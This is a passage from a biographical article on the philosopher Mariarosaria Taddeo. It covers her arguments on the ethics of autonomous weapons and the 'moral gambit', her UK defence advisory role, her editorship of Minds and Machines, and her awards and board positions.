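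The lower boundary is less clear than they suggest. They exclude landmines, which merely react to a trigger. But their example of an autonomous weapon that cannot learn has a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that then fires at it, which also sounds like a reaction to a trigger. They could answer that this weapon, unlike a mine, pursues a goal, but it is hard to see what the goal adds in so simple a case. The word "or" in the definition is also a problem because, read literally, it brings in software that only identifies targets for a human gunner. When the two restated the definition for their work on responsibility, they wrote "and", which would leave that software out.

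### The moral gambit

By 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard were asking who could take the blame when an autonomous weapon did something nobody had intended. In 2010 Taddeo had hoped that people would soon trust robots to spare civilians.

We normally blame people for an outcome only if they intended it, caused it, could understand its consequences and had a choice. A weapon that learns, or that meets an unfamiliar situation, may do harm that its makers and users did not intend and could not foresee, even if nothing malfunctions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

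Taddeo and Blanchard reject several ways of closing it. They argue that blaming the organisation lets individuals off, and cite the Nuremberg tribunal's insistence that individuals commit war crimes. Blaming a senior officer simply for holding the post risks creating a scapegoat. The usual rule of command responsibility assumes that commanders can foresee and prevent what their subordinates do, but they cannot do this with these weapons. Holding the whole network responsible, as in the 2021 principles, may encourage care but assigns no individual blame.

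Their own answer is the "moral gambit". According to *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to their argument, armed forces may use such a weapon only if a person accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. That person hopes nothing goes wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does. They must agree voluntarily, not on a superior's orders or as part of a job. The armed forces must also support them with eight safeguards, including interpretable models, thorough technical knowledge, traceable records, audits and a process for redress.

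Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to disable an unmanned radar station. If she knows the risks and freely accepts responsibility for whatever the drone does, Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit may be permissible. They think it is impermissible if the drone's purpose is to kill people, because she would be gambling with other people's lives. An unpredictable weapon cannot guarantee civilians the protection that the principle of distinction gives them. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be attacked, but on the understanding that an enemy will kill them intentionally and under shared rules, not because a machine did something unexpected.

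This makes the distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons crucial, and the two authors base it on a weapon's purpose rather than its effect. A drone sent to destroy a radar counts as non-lethal even if it might kill a passing technician, who never agreed to the gamble either. They require commanders to reduce the risk of death as far as possible but leave the acceptable level to later research. The permitted and forbidden cases therefore differ partly in the degree of risk.

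The demand for a free choice is also hard to meet in an army. *A Moral Bind?* considers the proposal in light of what its subtitle calls "institutional reality". An officer whose promotion depends on a superior may not feel free to refuse, and someone eager to use the weapon may accept the responsibility too lightly. Taddeo and Blanchard's safeguards help with information and training but do less to address ambition or pressure.

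Deverell challenges the ban on lethal systems from the other direction. He imagines a weapon with a 99% chance each of finding the right target, choosing the right munition and striking lawfully. He regards such a weapon as better than human soldiers and asks why an army should not use it. If the three steps are independent, the weapon would get all three right about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). Whether that is better than human soldiers is an empirical question, and he offers no figures for them.

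His question is still a good one, because Taddeo and Blanchard object to lethal systems to the extent that they are unpredictable. A sufficiently predictable weapon might avoid this objection, but the separate argument that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity would still apply. In the podcast, Taddeo called for standards on how much unpredictability a society will accept, but she did not propose one.

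### The book and its readers

Taddeo brought these arguments together in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which she described as the product of about 16 years' work. The Oxford Internet Institute dates its publication to December 2024, while a bookseller lists 13 January 2025. She wrote it partly because officials at the Ministry of Defence, Dstl and NATO worried that each department would handle ethics in its own way.

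The book includes her theory of cyber deterrence and the moral gambit, and it extends the analysis to intelligence work. AI can sift far more material than human analysts, but Taddeo identifies four risks in using it: intrusion into private life, opaque reasoning that weakens accountability, biased data, and a drift towards authoritarian government. She argues that intelligence agencies should tie each system to a defined purpose and keep the power to override it.

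Iraj Abid, of a strategic studies centre in Sindh, Pakistan, reviewed *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in a 2026 *Modern Diplomacy* article of the same title. Abid praises the book for joining the technical literature to ethics and defence practice, and disputes none of its main arguments, but notes that it puts principles ahead of detailed case studies. That is a limitation in a book meant to guide officials, who have to apply the principles to particular systems.

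Deverell also recommended the book but was more willing to disagree with Taddeo. He thought people discuss the risks of using military AI much more than the risks of not using it. He accepted that AI might escalate conflicts but said it might equally deter them, and he doubted that defence needs new laws. Taddeo replied that the main task is to work out how existing humanitarian law applies to AI, though she saw a gap in the law on cyber operations.

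Taddeo and Deverell also described the war in Ukraine differently. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an interview from February 2025 (Taddeo and Sutcliffe, 2025), Taddeo said that both sides had used autonomous weapons, though with a human operator "still, somehow, in the loop". A month later Deverell said that people were piloting most of the drones or had given them fixed coordinates. By Taddeo's definition, an operator's presence does not make a weapon less autonomous, so they may partly disagree about what "autonomous" means.

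### Professor at Oxford

Taddeo also rose at the OII during the same years, becoming associate professor in January 2020 and professor in September 2023. She directed its doctoral programme in information, communication and the social sciences from October 2021 to September 2024. Her professorship is a "title of distinction", which Oxford gives its existing academics in recognition of their work. It makes her a full professor in name but is not an appointment to an established chair.

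According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the research group she leads studies autonomous weapons, cyber conflict, surveillance and neurotechnologies, among other subjects. Its members include doctoral students working on AI and national security and on government responses to disinformation.

### The ministry's ethics panel

The OII says Taddeo has sat on the Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory panel on AI since 2021, but Wikipedia gives 2022. The later date may come from the policy the ministry published in June 2022. The panel advises a senior official and has no formal power to make decisions.

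In that policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), the ministry undertook to set out a clear process for adopting AI ethically. It also has five principles, which *The UK's AI Principles* describes as applying "from battlespace to back office". They resemble both the American list and Taddeo's:

| Subject | US Defense Innovation Board | Taddeo and colleagues | UK Ministry of Defence |
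|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI at all | – | Justified and overridable uses | – |
| Fairness and openness | Equitable; traceable | Just and transparent systems and processes | Bias and harm mitigation; understanding |
| Responsibility and control | Responsible; governable | Human moral responsibility; meaningful human control | Responsibility |
| Reliability | Reliable | Reliable AI systems | Reliability |
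| Effect on people | – | – | Human-centricity |

The overlap is weak evidence that she influenced the policy, because such lists were common by then. Her own paper cites a review that had found 84 ethical frameworks for AI. The most distinctive part of her proposal, its reliance on just war theory, has no obvious counterpart among the ministry's headings. She said in the podcast that the British, American and NATO principles were sound but would suit a bank, a hospital or a school equally well, because they do not address the use of force. She also pointed out that a policy lacks the democratic legitimacy of a law.

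Her work on definitions was no more visibly successful. In 2024 the ministry declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that a definition could lead to legal restrictions and so harm national defence.

The ministry's influence on Taddeo's work is easier to trace than the reverse. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) uses the ministry's principles as the test case for a method of turning general principles into specific requirements. Under this method, an independent ethics board would decide how to model a system's life cycle, work out what each principle requires at every stage, and set criteria for reconciling principles that conflict.

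### Can a defence ministry pay for independent ethics?

The Ministry of Defence, through Dstl, paid for much of this research, and two of its scientists helped to write the 2021 principles. One could object that a ministry is unlikely to fund an ethicist who might tell it to stop. The ministry also has its own reasons to want ethical guidance, as its policy warns that if it fails to address the risks of AI, "we risk losing public consent". The 2021 paper discloses the funding and says that its contents do not represent the ministry's views.

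Other complaints concern the ministry's own conduct. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards, but makes no charge against Taddeo.

Her conclusions seem independent of her sponsor. During the fellowship she and Blanchard argued that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, and that Britain's definition would let it use increasingly autonomous weapons without calling them autonomous. The objection that sponsorship influenced her work is stronger when applied to her choice of questions. Most of her work is about how armed forces should use AI, and she told Sutcliffe that "it would be reckless to discard AI capabilities in defence". Someone who opposes military AI altogether would want a fuller argument for that premise.

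In the 2025 interviews, Taddeo did not address the funding, but she explained why she works with defence organisations. She said that the officials she met were genuinely interested in ethics, and that an ethicist should point out opportunities as well as prohibitions. She also told Sutcliffe that citizens must scrutinise defence organisations. In her own papers, she proposes more oversight than the ministry has set up. Under the 2021 principles, independent bodies accountable to the public would vet AI suppliers, whereas the panel she sits on can only advise.

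## What editorial posts, honours and outside roles has she held?

Taddeo has more power as a journal editor than as a member of the ministry's panel. Since 2016 she has been editor-in-chief of *Minds and Machines*, a Springer Nature journal about artificial intelligence, philosophy and cognitive science. Her 2007 paper with Floridi on symbol grounding and her 2010 paper on e-trust had both appeared there.

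### *Minds and Machines*

The *Aims and scope* page of Minds and Machines lists subjects ranging from knowledge representation and the philosophy of computer science to simulation and the ethics of AI. The journal welcomes "strong stands on controversial issues" and critical replies to papers it has published. It also publishes special issues on single topics.

Springer Nature explains an editor-in-chief's job in *Editing a journal*, a guide for its outside editors. The editor first checks whether a submission fits the journal and seems sound, and may reject it without review. If it passes, the editor or a colleague chooses the reviewers. Springer Nature recommends using at least two, who should be independent of each other and of the editor. The reviewers only advise the editor, who is supposed to weigh their arguments, whichever verdict they recommend, and then decide.

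An editor who has collaborated or competed with a paper's authors should pass it to a colleague, who then makes the final decision. The same applies if the editor has a financial connection to the paper's subject. Editors-in-chief also help recruit the editorial board, commission articles and investigate suspected misconduct.

For special issues, guest editors do much of this work and recommend which papers to accept. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, by Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, introduced one such issue during Taddeo's editorship. The issue grew out of a project funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The journal also published the first year's results of AI4People, a European project on AI ethics, according to EISMD, the institute behind the project. The AI4People framework took four principles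 from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold someone accountable for them.

The 2020 volume of Minds and Machines includes Iason Gabriel's "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment", on which values AI systems should follow and who should choose them. It also includes a paper by Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti on the language model GPT-3, and Fintan Mallory's defence of a version of the Turing test. Taddeo wrote an editorial for the June issue on governing digital technology during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. In the same issue, Frank Dignum and colleagues simulated the pandemic's effects on health, society and the economy.

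The journal still publishes papers on its older subjects as well as on ethics. The papers researchr lists for 2025 and 2026 include one on how ChatGPT-4 performs in the Turing test, as well as work on AI in the courts and on the EU's AI Act.

For 2022, Minds and Machines reported an impact factor of 7.4 and first place among philosophy journals in Scopus, a citation database. The impact factor is the average number of citations that the journal's papers from 2020 and 2021, including those on GPT-3 and alignment, received in 2022. The average for papers from the previous five years was 5.9, so the newer ones were attracting more citations each. But interest in AI was growing quickly, and a few very popular papers can raise a small journal's average, so the impact factor is weak evidence of how well anyone edited the journal.

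### Books and other editing

Maize's *Mariarosaria Taddeo* and Women's Forum's *Mariarosaria Taddeo* add that in 2016 she became editor-in-chief of the Philosophical Studies Series, a line of books from the same publisher. It is unclear whether she still holds the post. Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi's *Dr Mariarosaria Taddeo*, written in 2023 or later, lists the series, but her current Oxford profile mentions only the journal. According to World Economic Forum's *Mariarosaria Taddeo*, she has also served on the executive editorial board of *Philosophy & Technology*, a Springer journal whose first editor-in-chief was Floridi.

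Much of her later work with Floridi has been editorial too. After their 2014 volume on information warfare, they edited a collection on the responsibilities of online service providers, published in 2017. *A Companion to Digital Ethics*, published by Wiley in 2025, covers the whole field.

### The Simon Award and the IACAP presidency

Taddeo won the Herbert A. Simon Award from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) in 2010, two years after her doctorate. The association grew out of meetings of philosophers who used computers to teach logic and, according to IACAP's *History*, held its first conference in Cleveland in 1986. By the time it adopted a constitution in 2004, its members were interested in every way that computing was changing philosophy. Hill, in *The Work and Inspiration of the International Association For Computing and Philosophy*, calls the association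 a "prominent player" in the philosophy of computer science.

The award is named after one of the creators of the Logic Theorist, an AI program from 1956. IACAP's *Call for Nominations* (2026) limits it to scholars within roughly ten years of their PhD whose original research is "likely to reshape debates" in computing and philosophy. A committee considers the nominations and makes a recommendation to the association's board. Winners usually give a keynote address at the annual conference. The award is thus given partly for the work a scholar is expected to do, whereas the association's Covey Award recognises a senior scholar's whole record.

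Taddeo is the earliest winner on the association's list. Later winners include Gualtiero Piccinini in 2014 and Carissa Véliz, of Oxford, in 2021. The 2026 list gives Taddeo's institutions as Hertfordshire and Oxford, where she was working when she won. But IACAP's 2015 call for nominations gave her institution as the Oxford Internet Institute, which is further evidence that she had some affiliation there before January 2016, the date of her first listed post.

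Taddeo became an officer of IACAP in January 2012, in charge of membership and promotions, according to the association's announcement after its elections. She was its president from 2013 to 2016. Her predecessors were Floridi, from 2006 to 2011, and Anthony Beavers, from 2011 to 2013. Don Berkich succeeded her.

During her presidency the association held its 2015 meeting at the University of Delaware, jointly with a conference on computer ethics. There she and the board gave the Simon Award to Michael Rescorla and the Covey Award to William Rapaport, two philosophers at different stages of their careers. IACAP's *Simon Award 2015* (2015) describes the research programme that earned Rescorla his award as "promising and impressive".

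### When did she win the World Technology Award?

Taddeo won the World Technology Award for Ethics in 2013, the year the World Economic Forum gives, although her Oxford profile and most others say 2016. The World Technology Network, which gave the award, named her as the ethics winner in *Winners of the 2013 World Technology Awards Announced* (2013) and listed her as a fellow at Warwick, where she then worked. The 2016 prize went to the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, according to the University of Twente's *Peter-Paul Verbeek wins World Technology Award on Ethics* (2016). Many of the profiles that say 2016 share whole sentences, so the mistake was probably copied from one biography.

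The World Technology Network gave these awards from 2000 to 2020, for work "of the greatest likely long-term significance" in about 20 fields. Its fellows, who were past winners and finalists, nominated candidates, and its staff added more from their own research. A smaller share of nominations came from people and companies nominating themselves. In 2013 there were more than 700 nominees. Fellows ranked their five favourites in their own category to determine the finalists, and the network picked the winners with help from advisers.

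The World Technology Network had announced the ethics finalists in September. Besides Taddeo, they were Floridi, Verbeek, Amy Gutmann, Debra Satz and Michael Zimmer. The other five were all established academics, and Gutmann was president of the University of Pennsylvania. People in Taddeo's category had a vote, but the organisers made the final choice. The awards also covered energy, which Tesla won that year, and policy, which Julian Assange won, as well as finance, marketing and entertainment.

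### Lists, a leadership programme and a state honour

In 2018 InspiringFifty named Taddeo one of fifty inspiring Italian women in technology. Two Dutch digital entrepreneurs, Janneke Niessen and Joelle Frijters, created the scheme in 2013, and it first ran in Italy in 2018. It aims to give younger women role models, under the motto *If she can see it, she can be it* (Fondazione Mondo Digitale). According to Politecnico di Milano's *InspiringFifty*, the EQL:HER network leads the initiative, which also aims to increase diversity in technology. Selection recognises professional standing and visibility rather than a particular piece of research.

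According to Taddeo's profiles, ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT, named her among the top 100 women working on the ethics of AI, but the profiles give different years. A biography from the Italian Ministry of Defence gives 2018, the Women's Forum gives 2020, and the European Internet Forum gives both.

The earlier listing may have come from Mia Shah-Dand, founder of the firm Lighthouse3, rather than from ORBIT. Women in AI Ethics credits her with the first "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list, from 2018. The following year ORBIT hosted a conference with almost the same name and planned a website with biographies of "all the original 100 Women", according to Cyber Security Oxford's *100+ Brilliant Women in AI & Ethics conference* (2019). Shah-Dand spoke there, as 5Rights Foundation's *Women in AI making technology work for society* records under the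 name Mia Dand, so she and ORBIT were probably promoting the same list. Either way, the list was meant to make women in the field easier to find and was not a research prize.

In 2020 the Women's Forum for the Economy and Society chose Taddeo as one of twelve "Outstanding Rising Talents", and its *Rising Talents Network* lists her. Rising Talents is a leadership programme for women the forum expects to become influential. The forum says it chose the 2023 American group for their skills, leadership, open-mindedness, international outlook and bravery (Women's Forum, *Rising Talents*). For the 2025 group, it took applications from women under 40 and asked them to act as ambassadors at its events. Business has a large part in the programme. The year before Taddeo's selection, the forum ran it with the investment company Eurazeo, the bank Lazard and the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (Women's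 Forum, 2019).

Her highest public honour came in 2023, when President Sergio Mattarella made her a Grande Ufficiale, the second highest of five ranks in the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic. The order rewards service to the nation in fields including scholarship, the economy and public office. The president usually confers the title on the government's recommendation, so it reflects the Italian state's regard for her rather than a vote by other philosophers.

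### Boards and advisory roles

Taddeo lists six outside roles, besides the Ministry of Defence panel, in an integrity statement on her Oxford Internet Institute profile. The years appear to be when she started each role.

| Year | Organisation | What it is | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Clearbox.AI | Turin company that produces synthetic data | Adviser |
| 2023 | Italian Institute of Technology | Publicly funded research institute based in Genoa | Board member |
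| 2023 | United Ventures | Milan venture capital firm that invests in technology | Board member |
| 2023 | BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) | British research programme on responsible AI | Member of the advisory body |
| 2023 | REMIT (Reignite Multilateralism via Technology) | European research project on technology and international cooperation | Member of the stakeholders' advisory body |
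| 2025 | Intesa Sanpaolo | One of Italy's largest banks | Member of the board of directors |

As a director of Intesa Sanpaolo, she shares legal responsibility for overseeing the bank, whereas an adviser to a start-up or a research programme gives opinions that others may ignore. Four of the six organisations are Italian, and none of the six is a defence body.

She also writes a column for the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. Her book on AI in defence has an Italian edition, *Codice di guerra*, published by Raffaello Cortina.
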